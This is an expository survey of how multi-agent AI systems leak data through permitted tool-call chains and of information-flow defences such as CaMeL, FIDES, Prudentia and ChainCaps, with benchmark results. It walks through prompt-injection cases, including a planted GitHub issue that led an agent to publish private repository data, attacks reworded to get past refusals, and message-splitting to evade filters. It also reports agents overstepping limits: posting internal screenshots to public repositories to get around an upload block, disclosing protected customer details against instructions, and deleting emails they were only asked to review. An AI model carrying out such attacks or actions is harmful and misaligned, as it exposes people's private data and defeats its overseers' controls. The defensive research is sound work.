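Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, built a similar graph of 998 tools from 20 popular open-source agent applications. They connected two tools if one's output fitted the other's input, or if one could store content that the other could read later. These rules produced many senseless chains. For example, a tool that summarises documents would fit a tool that creates a database index, because both handle text. Wu and colleagues therefore used a language model to discard chains that no plausible task would use, which left 2,388.

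In a manual check of 200 surviving chains, every link was real in 183, which indicates that most surviving chains exist. The check didn't measure how many real chains the model discarded, which matters more to a company that wants to rule out a leak.

Even when a chain exists, agents may rarely follow it. When Wu and colleagues gave agents a step-by-step request for each of the 200 chains, the agents completed the chain in 27% of runs. The researchers then used a model to rewrite each request based on what had gone wrong, and the rate rose to 95%. The 27% figure is therefore little reassurance to a company if outsiders can keep rewording their requests.

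In the full test, Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. These vulnerabilities let an attacker's input reach something dangerous, such as a system command, a database query or a request to an internal network address, rather than leaking private data. The same kind of graph can trace hostile text entering the system or private data, such as salaries, leaving it. The count also reflects a persistent attacker. On a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the original attack text worked in 18% of attempts, and versions altered to get past the model's refusals worked in 89%.

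### Four forms of the problem

Omar's salary leaked because one agent copied it into a store that another agent could read. Permitted calls can also produce a forbidden result in three other ways, and the closure is less helpful with them:

| Form | Example | What the closure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through a shared store | Payroll puts a salary in a note, and support mails the note | The whole route |
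| Disclosure after a permitted read | Support reads a payslip pasted into one customer's ticket and quotes it to another customer | A route that support also needs for ordinary replies |
| Accumulation of small disclosures | Support names one engineer in each reply until a customer has the full staff list | The route, but not how much has gone through it |
| Inference from permitted data | Support works out a salary from figures it is allowed to read | Possibly nothing |

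An agent can get around any rule that judges one message at a time by spreading forbidden content across several messages. Suppose a filter blocks every email that contains a complete salary. The support agent could send "84" in one email and "000" in the next, and both would pass. Wu and colleagues did the same with incoming content when they split an attack into harmless-looking fragments that a later step put back together. To stop such splitting, a policy needs some record of what an agent has already sent, so that it can limit combinations of calls.

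An agent can infer protected data without reading it. Suppose the shared notes give the company's total monthly pay as $412,000 in March and $418,500 in April. If Priya was the only person to join and nobody else's pay changed, she earns $6,500 a month. The graph records who may read and write each domain, so it can't show that two permitted numbers reveal a third. It would include an arrow from salaries to the totals if the program that adds them up is in the table, but a company might well leave that program out, reasoning that a total isn't a salary.

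### One agent is enough

A single agent can leak data if it can both read restricted data and write somewhere public. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, summarises it and emails the summary, with permission for every call.

The best-known demonstration is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published in May of that year. GitHub is a site where programmers store and discuss code in repositories, which can be public or private. A user had connected an agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to his GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. The data moved as follows:

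1. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in his public repository. Anyone can file an issue there, and one of them contained a prompt injection.
2. The agent read the issues and then read the user's private repositories.
3. It put what it had found into a pull request, which is a proposed change, in the public repository.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary. The account and its contents were set up for the demonstration. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the information never reached the file that the agent proposed to change. It was still exposed, because everyone can read a pull request before the owner accepts it.

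Combining the agent's permissions with the user's would not have blocked any of this. The user was entitled to read his private repositories and write to his public one, and he had given the agent the same access. Claude Desktop, the program he used, asks users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many choose "Always Allow". The company describes the problem as architectural and not as a bug in GitHub's server. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for finding such flows, but the sequence of calls supports the conclusion. The company proposes limiting each session to one repository, which is a rule about combinations of calls.

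GitHub has since added several protections:

- **Scanning for secrets.** GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls in public repositories and block those that contain an exposed secret, unless the user chooses to go ahead. GitHub gives tokens, keys and credentials as examples of secrets. A scan for these would probably have missed a salary or a plan to move abroad.
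- **Removing hidden text.** In December, GitHub (2025) began to strip invisible characters and other hidden content from issues and pull requests. An instruction in plain view still gets through.
- **Lockdown mode.** The December release also lets users hide material in public repositories from anyone who lacks permission to change the code there. This keeps a stranger's issue away from the agent, but users have to turn it on.

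Lockdown mode keeps strangers' text from reaching the agent but still lets private data flow to public pages. It therefore protects against this attack but not against an agent that publishes private material by mistake. It also interferes with tasks that require reading text from strangers, such as sorting issues and detecting spam. GitHub lists both among the tasks for which a project can turn lockdown mode off, provided there are other safeguards.

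Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes a bug in lockdown mode on servers that handle several users. The servers ran every lockdown check with the first user's credentials, no matter who made the request, so the check could produce the wrong result about which content was safe.

In *GitLost*, Levi reports the same underlying flow in GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows, where an outsider could get data out of an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones. Levi's employer, Noma Security, also sells protection for agents.

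### Leaks during ordinary work

Agents have published internal data without any attacker being involved. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Developers had asked coding agents to show that a change to a screen worked. The agents took screenshots but couldn't attach them to a pull request, because GitHub accepts such uploads only through a browser and the agents worked from a command line. Some got around this by posting the images in public repositories.

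At one manufacturer, the images showed a utility company's billing records. The agent was allowed to see the billing screen because its task was to check that screen, and it could create a repository under the developer's personal account. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. A company that had graphed its own systems would not have seen this route, because the public repository didn't exist until an agent made it.

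Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, measured a narrower version of the same failure. They gave models a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer through a tool. The models were not supposed to pass those four details to the tool. In most sessions, a memo of increasing urgency claimed that the details were required, for example for an audit. Reading the profile and using the tool were both permitted, so a pair table would have allowed every call.

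Five models from Anthropic and DeepSeek went through 24 sessions each. At least one protected detail appeared in the arguments of the tool call in 60 of the 120 sessions. This headline figure needs care, because in 30 of the sessions nobody had told the model about the restriction. The results by instruction were:

| What the model was told | Sessions with a protected detail in the call |
|---|---|
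| Nothing | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| Do not send them, and ignore any memo that says otherwise | 8 of 30 |

The fair figure for disobedience is therefore 40 of 90. Under the strictest instruction, the two DeepSeek models never disclosed anything, while the three Claude models did so in 8 of 18 sessions. When a model failed, the call contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. Reading the models' explanations would not have caught every failure, since the DeepSeek models never mentioned making an exception.

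Dong and colleagues intercepted the calls, so no data was sent. They used one invented task and ran a single session for each combination of model, memo and instruction, so their results don't estimate how often deployed agents leak data. But the results show that an instruction about where data may go is unreliable when only the model enforces it. Uppala found much the same for instructions about which tools to use.

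The experiment also tested whether the offer could reveal a customer's income even if the call didn't state it. Dong and colleagues changed the income from $75,000 to $175,000 or $275,000 and checked whether the offer changed. In 60 calls with the two DeepSeek models, the offer stayed at "standard" every time. When the rules allowed income to determine the offer, the models used it in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect. The result is reassuring, but it covers only two models and one kind of offer.

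### Memory that several people share

Many agents now keep a memory between conversations, and in a workplace or hospital several people may use the same agent. This memory works like the shared notes, except that the agent decides what to write in it and what to repeat to each person.

In *GateMem*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 91 long simulated histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households. At certain points, one of the people involved asked the agent a question, and the agent had that person's identity and the access rules. Some questions were legitimate, some were requests for information the person wasn't entitled to, and others were attempts to recover information that somebody had asked the agent to delete.

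No method did well on all three. Giving the model the entire history was the simplest method and the most useful. With it, GPT-5.4 answered 91.4% of legitimate medical questions correctly but failed 10.4% of the access checks, either by disclosing protected information or by not refusing or redacting when it should have. In the office histories, it failed 33.9% of the checks. Taking the access rules into account when retrieving memories reduced the office failure rate to 19.9%, but the model also gave fewer useful answers. In the medical histories, this didn't reduce the failure rate (10.9%), and the share of legitimate questions answered correctly fell to 37.1%.

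In one of the subtler failures, a relative asked whether a patient called Ortega had the dermatology chart or the chart for a sexually transmitted infection. One system marked its reply as redacted and then answered "dermatology". In a detailed breakdown for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, indirect questions like this caused more trouble than blunt requests.

In most of these tests, the model had to enforce the rules itself after seeing the protected information. The results are weak evidence about a memory that checks the requester first and returns only permitted records. Even there, an entry that mixes two people's information would be as hard to label as the ticket with a payslip in it.

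### When permissions can change

The closure gives a definite answer because the pair table stays fixed while the agents work. But many systems let programs create files and grant or revoke access, so new routes can appear over time. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether one can work out in advance what access such changes could lead to.

"Protection in Operating Systems" adds a list of commands to Lampson's access matrix. Each command checks that certain rights are present in the matrix and then carries out one or more basic operations, such as adding or removing a right or creating a row or column. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of permitted commands adds it to a cell that didn't already have it.

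"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. The proof makes the access matrix imitate a computer. Rows stand for the cells of the computer's memory, rights stand for the symbols in those cells, and creating a row adds more memory. The commands are arranged so that a particular right leaks if and only if the imitated program finishes. A procedure that could always predict the leak could therefore predict whether any given program will finish, which Turing showed to be impossible in 1936.

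The proof depends on commands that perform several basic operations and on a matrix that can grow without limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question becomes decidable if every command performs only one basic operation. It is also decidable if no command can create rows or columns, because there are then only finitely many possible matrices to search. The sixteen possible triples in the payroll and support example give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tables, which a computer can search quickly, but each additional triple doubles the number, so larger searches can take far too long.

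A fixed pair table avoids the difficulty because agents have no command that changes it. They can create any number of notes, but each new note joins an existing data domain, so the table never grows. Rights therefore cannot leak, but data still can, and the closure calculation is needed to check for that. Omar's salary reached the customer even though every right stayed where the administrator had put it.

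An agent's memory can bring back the problem of changing rights. A user may give an agent permissions in conversation and later narrow or withdraw them. The agent then relies on its notes about what it may do. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who has approval to order lunches and coffee from a caterer. A manager later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record happens to list the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent updates its memory to match. When somebody asks for $6,000 of refreshments, the agent places the order because its memory now lists them as permitted.

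Cerruti and colleagues tested this with histories from procurement, cybersecurity and finance that contained no attacks. One model wrote the memory, and another acted on it without seeing the original history. The table gives the share of unauthorised requests that the second model carried out, averaged over seven memory writers, when the memory consisted of structured records:

| How the first model wrote the memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
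|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, from the full history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Step by step, from the previous memory | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| Step by step, but rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |

The errors came from the memory, not from a tendency of the second model to act without permission. When the memory wrongly recorded a permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected the memory and repeated the same requests, the model still acted in 1 of 390 trials.

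Rebuilding the memory helps, but the table overstates the benefit because the finance histories happened to end with a rebuild. In a smaller procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed it. Another defence, which kept only permissions from people entitled to grant them, reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests carried out from 93.1% to 53.2%.

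The second model could consult only the memory. If the company also recorded the caterer's limit in a policy outside the agent, an enforcement point would refuse the order for refreshments regardless of what the memory contained. That protection doesn't cover permissions that exist only in conversation, such as a user's request to check with her before deleting anything. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an email agent lost such an instruction when it condensed its history, then deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review.

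## Can restrictions follow the data from call to call?

Omar's salary reached the customer because the payroll agent's note didn't carry the restriction on his salary record. Information-flow control tries to prevent this by attaching the restriction to the data, so that a copy or a summary stays restricted wherever an agent puts it.

### Three models from the 1970s

In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation described a security model for military computers holding documents at several classification levels. A program runs at the level of the person using it and may not read documents above that level, or write to any document classified lower than one it can read. This ban on "writing down" guards against software more than people. An officer cleared for secret files might never leak one, but a program he runs could contain hidden code that copies a secret file into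 a public one. Agents raise the same concern because a manager may be trustworthy while the model working for her follows a stranger's instructions.

Suppose the company ranks salaries above shared notes, and shared notes above outbound mail. The payroll agent reads salaries, so the ban stops it from writing shared notes, and Omar's salary never reaches the support agent. But the payroll agent also can't write "pay run finished" there. Bell and LaPadula exempted trusted programs from the ban, but somebody has to show that a program deserves the exemption, and nobody can yet do that for a language model.

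Kenneth Biba reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity instead of secrecy. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. Boebert and Kain found this kind of ranking unsuitable for their printer. Biba's strict policy would also stop the support agent, which sends mail in the company's name, from reading customers' tickets. Biba also described a less strict version, the low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read anything but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. An agent could then read a ticket, but it would lose the right to do anything that requires trusted input.

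Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave these rules a common form. Write *a* ⊑ *b* if data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. In a lattice, any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

When data with different labels is combined, the result takes the stricter label. If neither label is stricter than the other, the result takes a label that is stricter than both. A long chain of calls is no harder to protect than a single call, because each call either keeps the label or tightens it.

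Labels don't have to be ranks. A label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. In Omar's case this gives:

| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Omar's salary record | Omar, his manager, the payroll office |
| Payroll's note, written from the record | Omar, his manager, the payroll office |
| The customer's ticket | the customer, support staff, Omar's manager |
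| Support's draft reply, written from the ticket and the note | Omar's manager |

The customer is not in the last set, so an enforcement point in front of outbound mail blocks the reply. If the company also applied the labels to reading, the support agent would not have received the note, because nobody in support is on the note's list.

The label depends on where the data came from, not on what the text contains. A note that reads "Omar's back pay is settled" includes no figure, but it has the same three permitted readers as a note that includes his salary.

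### Why a language model spreads restrictions

In an ordinary program, an analyst can see from the code that a variable *z* depends only on *x* and *y*. A language model has no such code to inspect. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, point out that any text in a model's context may influence its output. Measuring that influence is difficult and usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer.

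The safe assumption is that a model's output depends on everything in its context, so the output gets the join of all the labels there. The context grows as the agent works, and its label can only get stricter. If the support agent handles forty tickets in one conversation and the third contains a pasted payslip, everything the agent writes from then on carries the payslip's restriction, and the system blocks the remaining thirty-seven replies. Integrity labels spread the same way, so one email from a stranger makes every later decision untrusted.

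Labels and policy checks can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) added both to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. The agent completed 93.3% of the AgentDojo tasks set in Slack without the checks but only 20.0% with them, even though nobody was attacking it.

One way to limit the spread of restrictions, described by Costa and colleagues, is to estimate which messages influenced an answer and then generate the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only their labels. Another way is to start a fresh context when restricted data arrives. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that creates isolated branches of an agent on demand.

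Most designs instead keep the data away from the model that makes the decisions. In Prompt Flow Integrity, a system by Kim and colleagues, a trusted agent plans the task and an untrusted agent with fewer permissions reads material from outside. The trusted agent receives only an identifier for that material, which it can pass to tools without seeing the content. The system also checks whether untrusted data is about to affect a privileged operation. No attack succeeded in tests on AgentDojo and on a benchmark of operating-system tasks. The system did useful work securely 55.7% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 27.8% for an ordinary agent, and 67.8% of the time on the operating-system tasks, compared with 2.6%.

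### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, takes the separation further. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, distinguishes CaMeL's pair of models, which protects the sequence of calls from an attacker, from the "capabilities" attached to values, which protect the data that goes into those calls. A capability here is a tag that records facts such as where a value came from and who may read it, whereas Hardy used the word for a reference that grants access.

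Suppose an employee asks the support agent to answer the customer's ticket about Omar using the shared notes:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the ticket, searches the notes for Omar, has a draft written and emails it to the customer.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the ticket and the note in variables that the planning model never sees.
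3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and the note and drafts the reply. If the ticket contains an instruction to email the salary table to a stranger, the draft may come out wrong, but the program still contains only the calls from step 1.
4. The interpreter records that the draft depends on both the ticket and the note, so the restrictions on both apply to it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the recipient with the people who may read the draft. If the note still carries the salary's restriction, the policy blocks the email.

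The program may contain conditions, such as "if the ticket is urgent, alert the manager". An attacker can influence which branch runs but can't add a new branch.

The planning model has to anticipate everything it might need. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most failures on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. A CaMeL agent may also carry on with the wrong data. In several runs, a helper agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for similar ones, which the main program used without detecting the mismatch.

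Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams in which one agent hands tasks to others. They split the tools in AgentDojo among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked cases for each model. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
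| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. CaMeL clearly helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two strongest models had little room to improve because these fixed attacks hardly worked on them even without CaMeL. This doesn't show that such models are safe without it, since attackers who adapt to a model do better, and entrants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to attacks, as it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks.

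These tests ran CaMeL without data policies, so they cover steps 1 to 3 of the example but not the comparison in step 5. They measure whether an attacker can add calls, but they can't show how often CaMeL would have kept Omar's salary from the customer.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks with no attacker, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models seem to write plans that cover more possibilities, so the loss may continue to fall.

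### What happens when one CaMeL agent instructs another

When each agent used CaMeL, all the successful attacks exploited the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with a request to summarize some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applications from a database, a second coordinates the work, and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

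The first two agents correctly keep the planted text in variables that their planning models can't see. The coordinating agent's program then puts the summary in a message to the third agent, after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The third agent treats any message from the coordinator as its user's request, so its planning model reads the attacker's instruction and adds an email to the plan. Each agent follows CaMeL's rules, but the untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes between them.

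Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and one for data, which is held in variables the planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it is passed on. This design stopped the remaining attacks but reduced completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

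The design covers teams arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the top one takes instructions from a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave communication through shared memory to future work. The payroll and support agents communicate this way, through the shared notes, so multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover the route Omar's salary took.

CaMeL's interpreter is another weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python makes information flow hard to analyse, partly because errors can change the order in which code runs, and recommends a simpler purpose-built language. The current interpreter can also miss a dependency when restricted data determines which branch runs but isn't itself copied.

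Tracking where data came from does not show whether it is true. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted false data instead of instructions still succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its policies on, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent.

### How FIDES hides data from the planner

In FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the agent picks each call after seeing the previous result, as agents usually do. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of allowed readers. The planner's context has both labels too. When part of a tool's result has a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

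In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The agent can't know what to do until it learns what the emails contain:

1. The emails arrive with an untrusted label, so FIDES hides their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks an isolated model with no tools whether the emails contain a meeting request. FIDES forces the answer to be yes or no.
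3. The planner reads the answer. The answer is untrusted, but its label also records that it holds a single bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. The policy can therefore allow the planner to go on and take actions.
4. The isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

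The planner can also open a variable and read everything in it. The context then takes the stricter label, and the agent can no longer make some calls, much as under Biba's low-water-mark policy.

FIDES checks calls against two main policies. A call with important effects must come from a trusted context, and a call may send data only to people allowed to read it. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers believed the benchmark had scored wrongly. Hiding the text therefore stopped most of the attacks, but the planner sometimes opened a variable that contained an attack, and then only the policy check blocked the resulting calls.

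Without attacks, the share of tasks completed was:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

In every area except travel, hiding data let the agent complete much of the work that the policies had blocked. In travel, the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent, and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, but the policy prevents payments after the agent reads an untrusted file.

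The results are less informative about secrets such as salaries. In the tests, FIDES hid data only if it was untrusted. A salary record from the company's own database is trusted, so its text would have gone straight into the planner's context and restricted everything the agent wrote afterwards. The tests also left out the restricted answers used in step 2. FIDES's formal guarantee covers copying data, but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of calls.

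### Counting approvals

An agent can ask a person for approval when a call would break a policy, instead of giving up. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this changes how agents with labels compare with ordinary agents, because companies often make ordinary agents ask before every important action. An agent with labels needs to ask only when a call would break a policy.

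They ran AgentDojo without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every request. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every important call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

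Prudentia extends FIDES by letting the planner see the labels and policies, and by requiring it to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). FIDES's planner was evidently opening variables, and so restricting itself, when it didn't have to.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia with a browser agent on copies of GitLab and Reddit. No attacks succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The user's tasks suited the design because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never needed to read the hidden text. Agents that work from screenshots can be harder to fit into the scheme. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports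 that FIDES hid the whole screen from such an agent's planner, so the researchers had to let the planner read some yes-or-no answers.

### How ChainCaps limits where a value may go

A label such as "confidential" doesn't specify where data may go. A company might want the payroll office to see a salary on screen and save it in one folder, but never email it. ChainCaps, by Jiang and colleagues, therefore gives every value a budget, the set of sinks (destinations) that the value may still reach. Each entry in the budget pairs an operation with a scope, such as writing files under a particular folder. Permission for a folder includes everything inside it.

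ChainCaps runs as a proxy between agents and their MCP servers. For each tool, somebody writes a manifest that describes where the tool gets data, what effects it can have and which sinks its output may reach. Write Init(*o*) for the starting budget of data from source *o*, Pass(*t*) for the largest budget that the output of tool *t* may have, and *B*(*x*) for the budget of value *x*. If the tool computes *y* from *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, the transfer rule is

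*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ).

Now let Req(*t*, *a*) be the sink that a call to tool *t* with arguments *a* would use. The sink rule is:

*Allow the call only if Req(t, a) is in B(x) for every value x that contributed to the arguments.*

Take the agent that has to summarise a salary spreadsheet and email the result, and suppose it also fetches typical salaries in the industry from the web:

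| Value or tool | Sinks allowed |
|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | screen |
| Industry figures from the web | screen, email |
| Output of the summarising tool, at most | screen, email |
| Summary | screen |

The summary's budget is {screen, email} ∩ {screen} ∩ {screen, email} = {screen}. The agent may show the summary to the user, but ChainCaps blocks the email because email isn't in the budget. Rewording the summary, translating it or adding more public data won't unblock the email, since every step intersects the budgets again.

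This leads to the non-amplification theorem. If ChainCaps allows a call without declassification, then

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every source *o* that contributed to the arguments, directly or through earlier calls.

In the proof, a value fresh from a source has that source's starting budget. Each tool only intersects budgets, so a derived value's budget never includes a sink missing from the starting budget of one of its sources. The sink rule requires a call's sink to be in the budget of every contributing value, so that sink must also be in every source's starting budget. If the salary table's starting budget excludes email, no sequence of calls that ChainCaps allows can email the table's contents. The theorem assumes that the manifests are correct and that the proxy observes the data flow.

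The budgets are labels in a lattice of Denning's kind, where smaller sets are stricter and the join is intersection. Jiang and colleagues show that a system with one named label for each policy would need 2^*m* labels to distinguish every combination of *m* sinks, while a budget needs only *m* bits. With twenty sinks, that is over a million labels compared with twenty bits. This is a good argument against a simple ranking such as "public, internal, secret", but a weaker one against FIDES, whose sets of readers work much like budgets.

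ChainCaps can't look inside the model either, so it keeps one budget for the whole context and intersects it with the budget of each item the model reads. One salary in the context can therefore block email for the rest of the session. Resetting the budget between tasks, which Jiang and colleagues call session isolation, limits the block to one task. The reset is safe only if the context is cleared too, because the agent could otherwise email a salary it read earlier.

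The theorem's assumptions matter for Omar's note, which the payroll agent writes in one session and the support agent reads in another. The salary's budget has to stay attached to the salary between the two sessions. If the notes server returns plain text and the proxy treats it as new data from the shared notes, the text gets the starting budget for shared notes, and the salary's restriction is lost. The company could leave email out of that starting budget, but then the support agent could never quote a note to a customer.

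### How well ChainCaps works

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 ordinary work, and ran each task three times per model. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached a forbidden sink or helped to authorise its use. The tests therefore measure leaks more directly than the latest CaMeL tests do.

| Model | Attack success, without and with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
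|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8%, 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2%, 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5%, 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6%, 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0%, 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call. Most of the attacks that still worked used a route the proxy couldn't fully monitor. For example, an agent could write a script that would send the data when run later, or pass the data through a chain of shell commands. Only a check in the operating system or the network would catch those attacks.

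How much ChainCaps disrupts ordinary work depends on the tasks. It wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of harmless tasks, and session isolation reduced this to 20%. A company whose agents routinely mix restricted and public data would probably see figures closer to these than to the 0–4% loss in the main test.

The quality of the manifests mattered even more:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
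|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People with no guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor manifests let most attacks through and blocked half the legitimate work. The attack rates are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that this test may have used as few as eleven attacks, so the exact percentages mean little. The gap is still large enough to be a concern, because the theorem's guarantee depends on correct manifests. If somebody forgets that a tool can send data out, ChainCaps may not check that sink. The checklist result is encouraging because a checklist costs far less than an expert.

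Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against simplified versions of other defences. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks, labels in the style of FIDES blocked 16.1%, and isolation in the style of Prompt Flow Integrity blocked 10.1%. Because the FIDES version used simple ranks instead of sets of readers, the comparison supports using detailed labels but doesn't show that ChainCaps is better than the full FIDES system.

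### Who may release restricted data?

Labels only get stricter, so unless a system can relax them, its agents will eventually be unable to share anything with anyone. For example, a payroll office may read every salary, but it also has to send payslips to employees and totals to the tax authority. Declassification removes a restriction on who may receive data. Endorsement, its counterpart for integrity, lets untrusted data influence decisions that normally require trusted data.

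In ChainCaps, releasing data requires a single-use signed token. The token is tied to one sink request and to the data's history, so an agent with approval to send one salary can't use the token to send a different salary or to send the same one somewhere else. This stops agents from forging or reusing approvals, but it doesn't determine who should be able to sign them.

For Omar's salary, all the candidates have drawbacks. The employee who supervises the support agent knows the customer needs an answer, but she has no authority over salaries, and showing her the draft would disclose Omar's. The payroll office has the authority but knows little about the customer. Omar has the strongest interest but may not know the email exists. The payroll office is the natural choice because it owns the data, but it would soon have a backlog if the company sent it every doubtful support email.

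FIDES and Prudentia can release data without asking anyone for approval. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, a call that sends data goes through if every recipient may read the data, or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. Under the second condition, a decision counts as intentional if no outsider could have influenced it. That is a reasonable defense against prompt injection, but Omar's salary leaked without any attack. If the support agent had kept the ticket's text hidden in a variable, its context would have stayed trusted, and this policy would have allowed the email. A company that worries about honest mistakes should require that every recipient be allowed to read the data, even when the context is trusted. Costa and colleagues describe a stricter option that requires both conditions.

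Endorsement can save many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. A user who endorses the email once lets the agent do all ten, instead of having to approve each call. The researchers deliberately gave Prudentia no similar option for declassification, because whether it is right to release private data depends on the recipient and the occasion. They prefer to ask about each call, which is more careful but produces the most requests.

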